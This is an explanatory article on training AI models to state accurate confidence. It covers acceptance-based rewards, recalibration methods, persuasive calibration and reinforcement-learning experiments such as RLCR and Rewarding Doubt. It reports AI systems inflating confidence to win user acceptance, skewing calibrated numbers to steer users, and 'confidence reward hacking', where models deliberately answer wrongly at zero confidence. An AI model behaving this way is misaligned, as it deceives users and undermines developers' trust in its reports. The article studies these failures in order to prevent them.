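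A developer might try to fix the acceptance reward by giving 1 for an accepted right answer and −1 for an accepted wrong one. If acceptance depends only on stated confidence, the expected reward is $(2p - 1)$ times the acceptance rate, where $p$ is the assistant's accuracy. The assistant then earns the most reward by stating 100% whenever its accuracy is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below. That is enough to decide whether to show a suggestion, which is how a coding product discussed later uses an acceptance threshold, but it doesn't produce a usable probability.

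### When users find out about overclaiming

These calculations assume that users never learn. Suppose instead that an honest assistant wins acceptance with probability 0.7 every time. An overclaiming one wins 0.9 on the first answer, after which users discover the exaggeration and accept only 0.4 of its answers for good. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, honesty pays if

$$\frac{0.7}{1-\gamma} > 0.9 + \frac{0.4\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

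Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ gives $0.7 > 0.9 - 0.5\gamma$, so honesty does better than overclaiming only if $\gamma$ is above 0.4. If users never discover the errors, overclaiming gets 0.9 every time and does better at any discount factor.

Most cases will fall in between. If each overclaimed answer has a probability $e$ of exposing the assistant, the same calculation shows that honesty pays when

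$$e > \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a 7% chance of exposure per answer is enough. If only errors can expose the assistant, users would need to catch about one error in five, since 40% of its answers are wrong. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the chance would have to be 67%, which is impossible under the same condition because catching every error would expose the assistant on only 40% of answers.

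The argument also requires that the system interact with the same user several times and that training attribute later rejections to the earlier exaggeration. Scoring each answer separately amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, and overclaiming then earns more reward (0.9 versus 0.7).

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about patience in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. In their model, an algorithm chooses which pieces of information a person may use to make a prediction, and the person gradually learns how much each piece is worth. In one example, a doctor has three tests and badly overestimates the importance of the most informative one. If the algorithm lets the doctor use all three, the doctor's squared error is 0.2525 at first and then zero, assuming one use is enough to learn what a test is worth. If it leaves out the misunderstood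 test, the error is 0.0925 at first and 0.09 from then on. Teaching the doctor therefore gives a lower total discounted error if the discount factor is above 0.64.

More generally, Noti and colleagues show that a more patient algorithm chooses more informative features, and that a sufficiently patient one chooses the most informative set. But their algorithm already aims for accurate human predictions, and the person reliably learns the truth from experience. Patience helps much less when a system aims for acceptance and its users rarely see outcomes.

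### When the user and the system adapt at once

Improving a system's calibration can also mislead users who have learned to correct for its overconfidence. Suppose an assistant's "90%" answers are right 75% of the time, and a regular user has learned to read "90%" as 75%. In odds, this correction turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, which is division by three. The developer then fixes the calibration, so the assistant labels the same answers "75%". The user keeps dividing the odds by three, turns 3 to 1 into 1 to 1, and reads the answers as 50% likely to be right.

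The user's belief was exactly right before the fix. Now the display is correct, but the user's belief is 25 points too low. Someone who could get 60% of these questions right alone would start to reject answers that are right 75% of the time. The size of the error depends on how the user discounts the displayed confidence. In the model that Li and Steyvers fitted, dividing the odds by three is a change in baseline trust. A user who had instead halved their confidence sensitivity would read "75%" as about 63%.

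With outcome feedback, the mistake is temporary. A user with a learning rate of 0.2 would need about eight outcomes, on average, to narrow the gap to 5 points. But a user who rarely learns whether answers were right could stay too sceptical for a long time.

The problem gets worse if the system also adjusts to users' beliefs. Suppose the developer notices that users read "75%" as 50% and restores the old "90%", just as users learn to take "75%" at face value. Users now believe the inflated figure, and the cycle can start again. Smaller adjustments on both sides would stop the swings, but the system could settle on any amount of exaggeration, as long as users corrected for it. If the system learns from correctness instead, its target doesn't depend on users' beliefs, and users have only one fixed relationship to learn.

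*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that updating an AI can hurt a team's performance by invalidating what users have learned about when the AI errs. Online workers decided 150 times whether to accept an AI's label for an object or have the correct label computed, at an opportunity cost. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. The AI's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams with the updated AI did worse than teams that kept the old one if the update introduced errors on objects the AI had previously labelled correctly, and better if it introduced no new errors.

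That update changed which answers were wrong, and nobody has shown that changing stated confidence does as much damage. Bansal and colleagues propose retraining with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. The equivalent for confidence might be to change the scale rarely and tell users when it changes.

### When a developer needs reinforcement learning

A developer with an answer key can usually correct an assistant's stated confidence with ordinary recalibration instead of reinforcement learning. Once the developer knows that an answer was wrong, they can calculate the reward for every confidence the assistant could have stated, so the assistant doesn't have to try them out.

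Platt scaling, which *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, dates to 1999, is a standard method. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, the developer fits a logistic regression to the model's scores and learns a scale and a shift. If $z$ is the original confidence in log-odds, the corrected confidence is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with no shift ($b = 0$). Guo and colleagues found that this simpler method was often the most effective way to calibrate neural networks.

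The tax assistant from the first section was right on 70% of its "90%" answers and 68% of its "60%" answers. Platt scaling would correct the scores to 70% and 68%, with $a \approx 0.05$ and $b \approx 0.73$. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it moves both scores towards 50% or both away from it, and here one has to fall and the other has to rise. Recalibration changes the probability assigned to each score, but it can't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

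Recalibration works best when the confidence scores already rank answers well. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports roughly this situation in agents built on language models. Their stated confidence was useful for ranking but consistently exceeded their success rate, so users couldn't read it as a probability without recalibration.

Recalibration depends on accurate labels. If the developer fitted Platt scaling to the thumbs-up data instead, the 60% assistant would learn to state 77% confidence, just as it would with the Brier reward.

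Reinforcement learning becomes useful when feedback covers only the action the system took. Sutton and Barto call this evaluative feedback. If a user rejects an answer stated with 70% confidence, the system doesn't learn whether they would have accepted it at 80%, or whether 80% would have made them more suspicious the next week. It can find out only by trying different actions and tracking the results.

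*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) models how likely a person is to follow a machine's advice, and lets the machine withhold advice because people may not want it constantly. The machine therefore has to learn when advice is worth giving. It can't learn this from correct answers alone, because the value of giving advice depends on how the person responds.

Even with an answer key, a developer may also use reinforcement learning to directly train the confidence statements a language model writes in its text. This choice of training method doesn't change what correctness labels reward.

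### Arguments for other targets than calibration

So far, calibration has been the standard of success. Some researchers argue that the best-calibrated number isn't always the most helpful one to show.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) starts from people's tendency to underuse advice. Participants identified paintings, cities, sarcasm or income levels, then saw advice and could revise their answers. They changed their responses only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these changes, then used it to find the adjustment to the advice's confidence that should make people's final answers most accurate. The adjustment made the advice look much more certain without changing the recommended answer.

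In new experiments, people who saw the exaggerated confidence generally did better. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time for paintings and about 87% for cities, while people in the earlier data were right 64% and 71% of the time on their own. When advice is that much more accurate than people are alone, they usually gain by following it more often, so almost anything that makes it more persuasive will help.

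This probably explains much of the conflict with the city-guessing experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, where an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one. The AI in that experiment was only slightly more accurate than the people it advised, so they had little to gain from extra persuasion.

Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants roughly how accurate the advice was overall, but gave no feedback on individual questions. They also assumed that people don't change how they respond to the AI, and list this as a limitation. With feedback, users could learn to discount the AI's exaggerated confidence, and the developer would have to exaggerate it more to get the same effect. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) also proposes training an AI to improve the performance of the human-AI team, and likewise notes that users' expectations may change as they learn.

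Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions. A sensible user here is someone who never becomes less willing to follow a prediction when the AI's confidence, or their own, goes up. In an example with the same structure, a user forms a first impression of each answer from the tax assistant before seeing the assistant's confidence.

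| Stated confidence | User's first impression | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 8 |
| 80% | Comfortable | 80 | 72 |
| 60% | Doubtful | 20 | 12 |
| 60% | Comfortable | 80 | 48 |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 100 answers it states at 80% confidence are right, and 60 of the 100 at 60%. But answers that seem doubtful to the user are much more likely to be wrong at 80% than at 60%. This could happen if the assistant's confident mistakes mostly come from applying another country's tax rules, which the user vaguely senses. The best policy is to reject the doubtful answers stated at 80% and follow all the others, which gives 144 correct decisions out of 200. This requires the user to trust a doubtful answer more when the assistant is less confident. A user who won't do so can make at most 140 correct decisions.

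The paper proposes calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the assistant would show 40% instead of 80% when the user is doubtful, and 90% when the user is comfortable. The paper proves that a sensible user can then do as well as possible, or nearly so if the correction is approximate. This is finer calibration, so it doesn't support exaggerating the AI's confidence. The method needs correct answers for fitting, a yes-or-no outcome and a record of what the user thought before seeing the AI's confidence, which most people who ask a chatbot a question never supply.

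A later experiment suggests a modest practical gain. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile, with help from an AI. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied how well people's own confidence aligned with the AI's by biasing which cards people saw. When people's first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group, but these groups had also seen different selections of cards. A more direct test kept the card selection the same and corrected only the AI's confidence, which raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points.

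*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar requirement to conversations. Each day, a person and a model take turns stating a probability until they roughly agree, and then learn the outcome. "Conversation calibration" requires each party's estimates to be right on average whatever the other's last estimate was. If both meet this requirement over enough days, they come within $\varepsilon$ of each other on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. Their final estimates also have a lower squared error on those days than either party's initial ones.

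The bound allows up to 1,000 rounds to reach agreement within 10 points on 90% of days, although real conversations might need far fewer. If the parties exchange only their preferred actions, the bound falls to 100. Collina and colleagues show how to make any model conversation-calibrated, but the person has to meet the condition too, which is hard for users who rarely see outcomes. The theory also assumes that both sides act in good faith.

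Actual miscalibration may be useful in teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another group saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's classifications. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its expected calibration error fell by 4.6 points. People in this group mainly learned to give fewer extreme answers, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did.

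Exaggerated confidence helped people who ignored too much good advice, and understated confidence helped people who were too sure of themselves. A developer would need to know which problem a user has, and whether the aim is to improve the user's current decision or their later judgment.

### The objection that this misinforms users

An interface that shows 90% confidence in answers that are right 75% of the time gives users false information, even if they make better decisions as a result. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user, and write that they don't propose the method for practical use.

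The harm may extend beyond the decision the developer had in mind, because someone might use the same 90% figure to decide whether to buy insurance, get a second opinion or warn a colleague. A transformation that helps the average user also misleads those who already weigh the advice correctly.

A developer can use the same technique for its own benefit and against the user's interests. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies how a party can skew its predictions to influence someone's actions while keeping the calibration error small enough to preserve trust. The mathematics is the same whether the aim is to get a patient to take a useful test or a customer to buy something.

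Requiring calibration would stop an assistant from exaggerating its confidence overall, but it could still steer users. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are 90% likely to be right, half are 50% likely, and the user follows any answer given at 70% or above. If the assistant states these probabilities, the user follows half of its answers. If it says "70%" every time, the user follows all of them, and the assistant is still perfectly calibrated because 70% of its answers are right on average. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies how a sender can best persuade under a related condition, which requires predictions to be unbiased among the cases that lead to each action. Saying "70%" every time meets that condition too. Rewarding an assistant for acceptance can therefore favour less informative confidence statements even when the developer enforces calibration.

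Noti and colleagues point out that no formal line separates simplifying information for someone from manipulating them, and that people judge such cases differently depending on the stakes. One way to avoid the problem is to calibrate any number described as the chance of being right, and to use a separate message for other aims. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants might have followed the advice more often if the screen had shown how accurate it was compared with people working alone. The cautious probabilities in the blood-cell experiment came from a model trained on human judgments, so the screen could have presented them as a sign of how hard skilled people would find each image. It is not known whether such labels would work as well as the altered confidence.

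## Training experiments that reward accurate confidence

Training a system on users' verdicts and acceptances tends to inflate its stated confidence, so the obvious alternative is to train it on whether its answers were right. Researchers have tried this with a simple classifier that a person corrects after every attempt, and with language models whose responses a program checks against an answer key.

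*Closed-Loop Uncertainty* (2023), by Bishof, Scheuerman and Michael of the US Naval Research Laboratory, comes closer to having a system learn its confidence from users. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust a classifier's confidence based on a person's corrections.

### Learning from corrections to a threshold

In the task, a person looks at a curve that falls from high to low and marks the point where it becomes low. A simple statistical classifier predicts that mark from the person's previous six marks. The prediction counts as right if it falls within a set distance (the tolerance) of the person's mark. The machine then receives the person's mark. A second classifier supplies the original confidence, which is usually much too low.

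Bishof and colleagues shift this confidence with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings in each state. They use only three states, based on whether the original confidence has fallen by more than 33 points since the previous curve, risen by at least 33 points, or done neither.

The 15 actions run from −1 to +1 in steps of 1/7. A positive action closes that fraction of the gap between the confidence and 100%, and a negative action removes that fraction of the confidence. An action of +1/7 therefore moves 0.50 to 0.57:

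$$0.50 + \tfrac{1}{7}(1 - 0.50) = 0.571$$

The system calculates the reward using the machine's average accuracy over as many as 24 earlier trials. $D$ is the mean squared gap between that average and the original confidences, and $D'$ is the same gap for the adjusted ones. The reward is $1 - D'$ if the adjustment made the gap smaller and $-D'$ if it didn't.

Suppose the original confidence was 50% on every recent trial, and the machine was right on 80% of them.

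| Action | Adjusted confidence | $D'$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/7 | 42.9% | 0.138 | −0.138 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.090 | −0.090 |
| +1/7 | 57.1% | 0.052 | 0.948 |
| +4/7 | 78.6% | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The system then updates $Q$, its estimate of the action's value in that state, with a learning rate and a discount factor of 0.1 each:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + 0.1\,\bigl(R + 0.1\,\max Q_{\text{next}} - Q\bigr)$$

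Here $R$ is the reward and $\max Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimate in the next state. If all estimates start at zero, trying +1/7 once raises its estimate to 0.095. The system tries actions at random to learn about them, but it reports confidence using the action with the highest estimate so far.

This reward hardly distinguishes a small improvement from an almost perfect one (0.948 against 0.9998). With such a low learning rate, how often the system has tried an action can matter more than how good the action is. Trying +1/7 twice gives that action a value of about 0.18, while trying the much better +4/7 once gives it about 0.10. Each run also has only 35 trials, so if the system makes one update per trial, it can't try all 45 combinations of state and action. It can quickly learn to raise its confidence, but it has little chance to learn by how much.

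The reward also compares every confidence in the window with the same average accuracy. The system would therefore get the highest reward by stating 80% on every trial in the example, much like the assistant in the first section that gave all its answers 68.5%. The reward gives it no incentive to state lower confidence for the predictions that are likely to be wrong.

### What the 45% improvement means

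Bishof and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times, with 35 trials in each run. The curves changed every seven trials, from a sharp drop to smooth slopes and then to several kinds of noise. At each trial, they compared the confidence in each run with the share of the 30 runs in which the machine was right.

Averaged over ten tolerances, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 50 percentage points to 29. Bishof and colleagues report this as a 45% average improvement because their score is one minus the gap, which rose from about 0.50 to 0.71.

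The adjusted confidence did worse than the original in the first trial after the change to smooth slopes and in the first trial after noise appeared. Accuracy dropped sharply both times. The original confidence was generally too low, so it happened to be closer to the actual accuracy after each drop. The learning system had raised its confidence and could not adjust to the change until it received a correction. It usually recovered within the next few trials.

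The 45% is less impressive than it sounds, because the original confidence was so bad. At five of the ten tolerances, it was off by more than 50 points on average, so stating 50% every time would have been better. Always stating 100% would also have beaten the learning system on the paper's own score, at eight of the ten tolerances. A machine that did this would be off by its error rate on average, so its score would equal its accuracy, which averaged 0.79. Since always stating 100% doesn't help anyone find errors, a good score here doesn't show that the confidence would be useful.

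A more informative comparison in the appendix started with a simple rule that set confidence to 100% if the previous prediction was right and 0% if it was wrong. Adding Q-learning to this rule changed little, making results slightly worse in the first phase and slightly better from the third phase on. Apparently, most of the benefit of the corrections was available without reinforcement learning.

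Bishof and colleagues also chose the window length and the numbers of states and actions that scored best across all trials and runs, apparently the same trials and runs they used for the evaluation. This could have made the results look slightly better, although they found that only the number of states made much difference. I think the weak starting point is the bigger problem.

The corrections in this task were also unusually reliable. The machine predicted where a particular person would put the mark, so that person was right by definition, whereas someone who corrects a tax deadline can be mistaken. The researchers had collected the marks before running the experiments, so nobody saw or reacted to the machine's confidence, and the researchers did not measure trust. The experiment shows that a series of reliable corrections can move a badly underconfident score in the right direction,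 but it does not show whether users would rely on the machine more appropriately as a result.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* involved people using an image-classification system that predicted the user's trust, assessed its own ability and decided when to ask for help. More accurate self-assessment increased trust, reduced over-reliance and under-reliance, and improved the human-AI team's performance. These results are evidence that accurate confidence helps users, but they don't show that a system can learn it from users' corrections.

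### Why right-or-wrong rewards allow confident guessing

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the tax assistant has a 10% chance of guessing an obscure deadline correctly, guessing earns 0.1 on average. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the assistant does better by guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so claiming to be 95% sure of a guess doesn't lower it.

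Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a simple change, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model states an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, it is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the assistant can give one deadline that is 60% likely to be right or another that is 10% likely.

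| Answer and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely, stated at 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 60% likely, stated at 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.24 |
| 10% likely, stated at 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

For any given answer, the model earns the most by stating the true probability, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If that probability is $p$, the average reward is

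$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that they hold for other proper scoring rules if the penalty is bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

The reward discourages presenting a guess as a near certainty, but it still doesn't discourage guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, which is slightly better than nothing. Discouraging false certainty may be enough for users, since an answer marked "10%" is easy to ignore.

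### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 maths problems.

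The researchers also tried a method that is simpler to understand but doesn't take less compute. They trained the model with the right-or-wrong reward, then trained a second model to predict whether each answer is right. The table shows results for the better of two such classifiers. "New questions" come from datasets not used for training, and calibration error is the expected calibration error in percentage points.

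| Training data and method | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, new questions | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 40% | 53 | 53% | 40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 37 | 54% | 46 |
| HotpotQA: the same, plus classifier | 63% | 7 | 54% | 24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62% | 3 | 56% | 21 |
| Maths: before training | 56% | 39 | 48% | 45 |
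| Maths: right-or-wrong reward | 73% | 26 | 53% | 49 |
| Maths: the same, plus classifier | 73% | 10 | 53% | 27 |
| Maths: RLCR | 73% | 10 | 51% | 25 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. A news article from MIT EECS, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%, which matches the fall from 37 points to 3 on HotpotQA. On new questions, the error fell from 46 points to 21. That is a large improvement, but 21 points is still about twice the average error of the tax assistant in the first section. The remaining error matters because real users ask many kinds of questions.

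The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward seems to have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every HotpotQA question. It was wrong on 37% of them, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, exactly what constant certainty would produce. MIT EECS quotes Isha Puri, one of the lead researchers, as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning actively hurts calibration. That is true of the new questions, but on familiar questions calibration error fell, because the model became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed about the same.

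The classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on calibration error, which supports the earlier point that a developer with an answer key doesn't necessarily need reinforcement learning. RLCR's advantages are that it needs only one model and that its confidence does a better job of ranking unfamiliar answers. After training on HotpotQA, a right answer to a new question had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time with RLCR, compared with at most 60% with the classifiers. Chance would be 50%. (This measure is called AUROC, and it counts ties as half.)

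The ranking advantage didn't hold on familiar maths problems, where the figure was 67% for RLCR and 78% for the classifiers. RLCR matched them only when the model was first trained on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. That version was also the best calibrated on new questions, with a calibration error of 18 points, but its accuracy there fell to 44%.

RLCR also makes the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, which could have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested the reward and the analysis separately. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 3 points to 9 and cut the length of its output by more than half. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

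Another test measured whether the model's confidence scores for different answers to the same question were consistent. If an assistant is 70% sure that a deadline is the 15th, it shouldn't be 60% sure that it is the 30th when asked again, because the two add up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's scores added up to roughly 100%. On unfamiliar questions, the total was often higher, although less so than for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

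### Training the confidence without touching the answer

In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers the question, and training changes only the confidence it then states, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. It is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, which is the cross-entropy loss from Li and Steyvers' model with the sign reversed.

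The logarithmic score penalizes wrong answers given with near certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap it.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They then tested it on TriviaQA and on multiple-choice questions about medicine (MedQA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA).

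| Questions | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 35 points | 2 points | 59% | 86% |
| MedQA | 45 points | 11 points | 51% | 66% |
| CommonsenseQA | 28 points | 29 points | 54% | 64% |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, as intended. The improvement carried over well to medical questions, but on common-sense questions the model became better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct without becoming better calibrated. A developer could fix that with ordinary recalibration if they had some labelled common-sense questions, but without them might not notice the problem.

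The method also worked less well on some other models. Qwen-2.5-3B started with a calibration error of 53 points on TriviaQA and still had 15 after training. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations reduced the error to 2 points. On TriviaQA, the classifier had a lower calibration error than the method for all five models tested, but it ranked answers less well for four of them. It also did worse on both unfamiliar datasets.

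Keeping the answer fixed means the model can't learn to answer better at the same time, but it also removes a dangerous shortcut.

### When a wrong answer earns more

If a developer trains both the answer and the confidence with only the negative Brier score as the reward, a model can maximize its reward by giving useless answers with perfectly calibrated confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, earns −0.24 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0% confidence, earns 0, the highest possible reward.

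Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained several small language models with different rewards. When the reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

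Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if it is large enough compared with the penalty for miscalibration. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns, on average,

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 1$, this is the RLCR reward, $p^2$, which is never negative. With $k = 2$, it becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. On those questions, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. If the penalty is the logarithmic score with a weight of 1, the same is true when $p$ is below about 65%.

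The results on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources follow this pattern closely. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty with weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty with weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic penalty with weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
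| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, some models given these flawed rewards were answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The damage from a flawed reward varied by dataset. Doubling the Brier penalty brought accuracy close to zero on DeepMath-103K but barely changed it on BigMath. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove to be safe, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, still reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%. The proofs describe what a model would do if it maximized the reward perfectly, but training can go wrong before the model reaches that point.

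Tan and colleagues also found that sound rewards can push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, because some fall off faster on one side of the true probability, where they all peak on average. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward under the Brier score by 0.04, compared with stating 70%. Under the hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by 0.130 and stating 50% by only 0.047. A model that can't pinpoint the right number should therefore err on the low side, and models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident than the others.

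A developer could use this to choose whether to risk overconfidence or underconfidence. For a question about a tax deadline, some unnecessary doubt might be acceptable to avoid false certainty. But users may then rely on the AI too little, as participants did in the city-guessing experiment, where the AI was more accurate than its stated confidence suggested.

### Matching the model's internal state

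So far, accurate confidence has meant confidence that matches how often the answers are right. Other researchers study whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty. They call this match faithful calibration, and they usually estimate the internal uncertainty by asking the model the same question many times and checking how often its answers agree.

If the tax assistant gives the same deadline in nine out of ten attempts, stating 90% confidence would be faithful. But if it has learned an outdated rule and answers only 60% of similar questions correctly, 90% is 30 points too high. Stating 60% would be calibrated but unfaithful. Faithful confidence shows the user how consistently the model gives an answer, but the user still has to know how often answers given that consistently are right.

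In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to be faithful in this sense. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence it writes. The researchers compare these scores with the model's consistency over repeated answers and calculate the share of sentences in which the two are close. The model must also predict that share, and training gives extra weight to responses where it predicts well.

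Let $F$ be the actual share and $\hat{F}$ the model's prediction. The accuracy of the self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2$$

If a response is more faithful than the average of several responses to the same question, the training signal for its faithfulness is multiplied by $1 + Z$. For example, if three of four sentences have faithful confidence and the model predicted 95%, $Z$ is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If the model predicted 25%, the multiplier is still 1.75. The multiplier is close to 2 unless the prediction is very bad, so part of any benefit could come from giving faithfulness more weight.

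The researchers trained each model on 2,000 trivia questions and tested it on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score in the table compares the model's internal confidence with correctness, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
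| Llama 3.1 8B, with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, with self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Rewarding self-assessment made both models report their internal confidence more faithfully. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, it gave a better Brier score for Qwen but a worse one for Llama. So a model can become better at reporting its internal confidence while that confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

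Faithfulness appeals to developers because they can measure it from the model's repeated answers, without an answer key. However, Liu and colleagues also reward accuracy and factual calibration to keep them from getting worse, so their full method does need correct answers. A user deciding whether to file a tax return by the 15th mostly needs to know whether the date is right, and faithful confidence helps only to the extent that the answers the model gives more consistently are also more likely to be correct.

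### Where the correctness labels come from

None of these language-model experiments used corrections from live users. The training questions came with reference answers, so a program could grade thousands of responses. Users of a chat assistant ask questions without reference answers, and they rarely say whether the reply turned out to be right.

Even automatic marking makes mistakes. For TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues count an answer as right if it shares enough words with a reference answer (an F1 score above 0.5). If the reference were "30 April 2026", the answer "15 April 2026" would share two of its three words, score 0.67 and count as right. Damani and colleagues require an exact match on HotpotQA, so "April 30" would count as wrong if the reference were "30 April". Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can affect the model's confidence. A checker that accepts wrong answers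 inflates confidence, just as users do when they approve wrong answers.

Users' corrections are harder to use because most answers don't get one. If a developer trained only on answers that drew a correction, almost all of them would be wrong, and the assistant would learn to state a confidence near zero. Counting every uncorrected answer as right would make the assistant overconfident, since users miss many errors. Corrections also come mostly from people who already know something about the subject, so the assistant would get the fewest on the questions where its users depend on it most.

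A developer could instead pick answers at random and pay experts to check them, whether or not the user complained. About 370 checked answers are enough to estimate the accuracy of one kind of answer to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That would be enough for simple recalibration, though Damani and colleagues used far more examples, 15,000 to 20,000, to train a model. The developer could also use the sample to adjust for mistakes in the much larger number of unchecked corrections, as with users' verdicts.

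## Experiments with systems that adapt their advice to each user

Training on correctness changes an AI's stated confidence. Other systems leave the stated confidence unchanged and learn what kind of help to show each user. If the tax assistant is 60% sure of a deadline, recalibration affects whether the screen shows 60% or 90%. A system that adapts its help determines whether a particular user sees the deadline, a hint or nothing. Such a system can improve people's reliance on the AI without improving the AI's calibration.

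### Choosing what help to show

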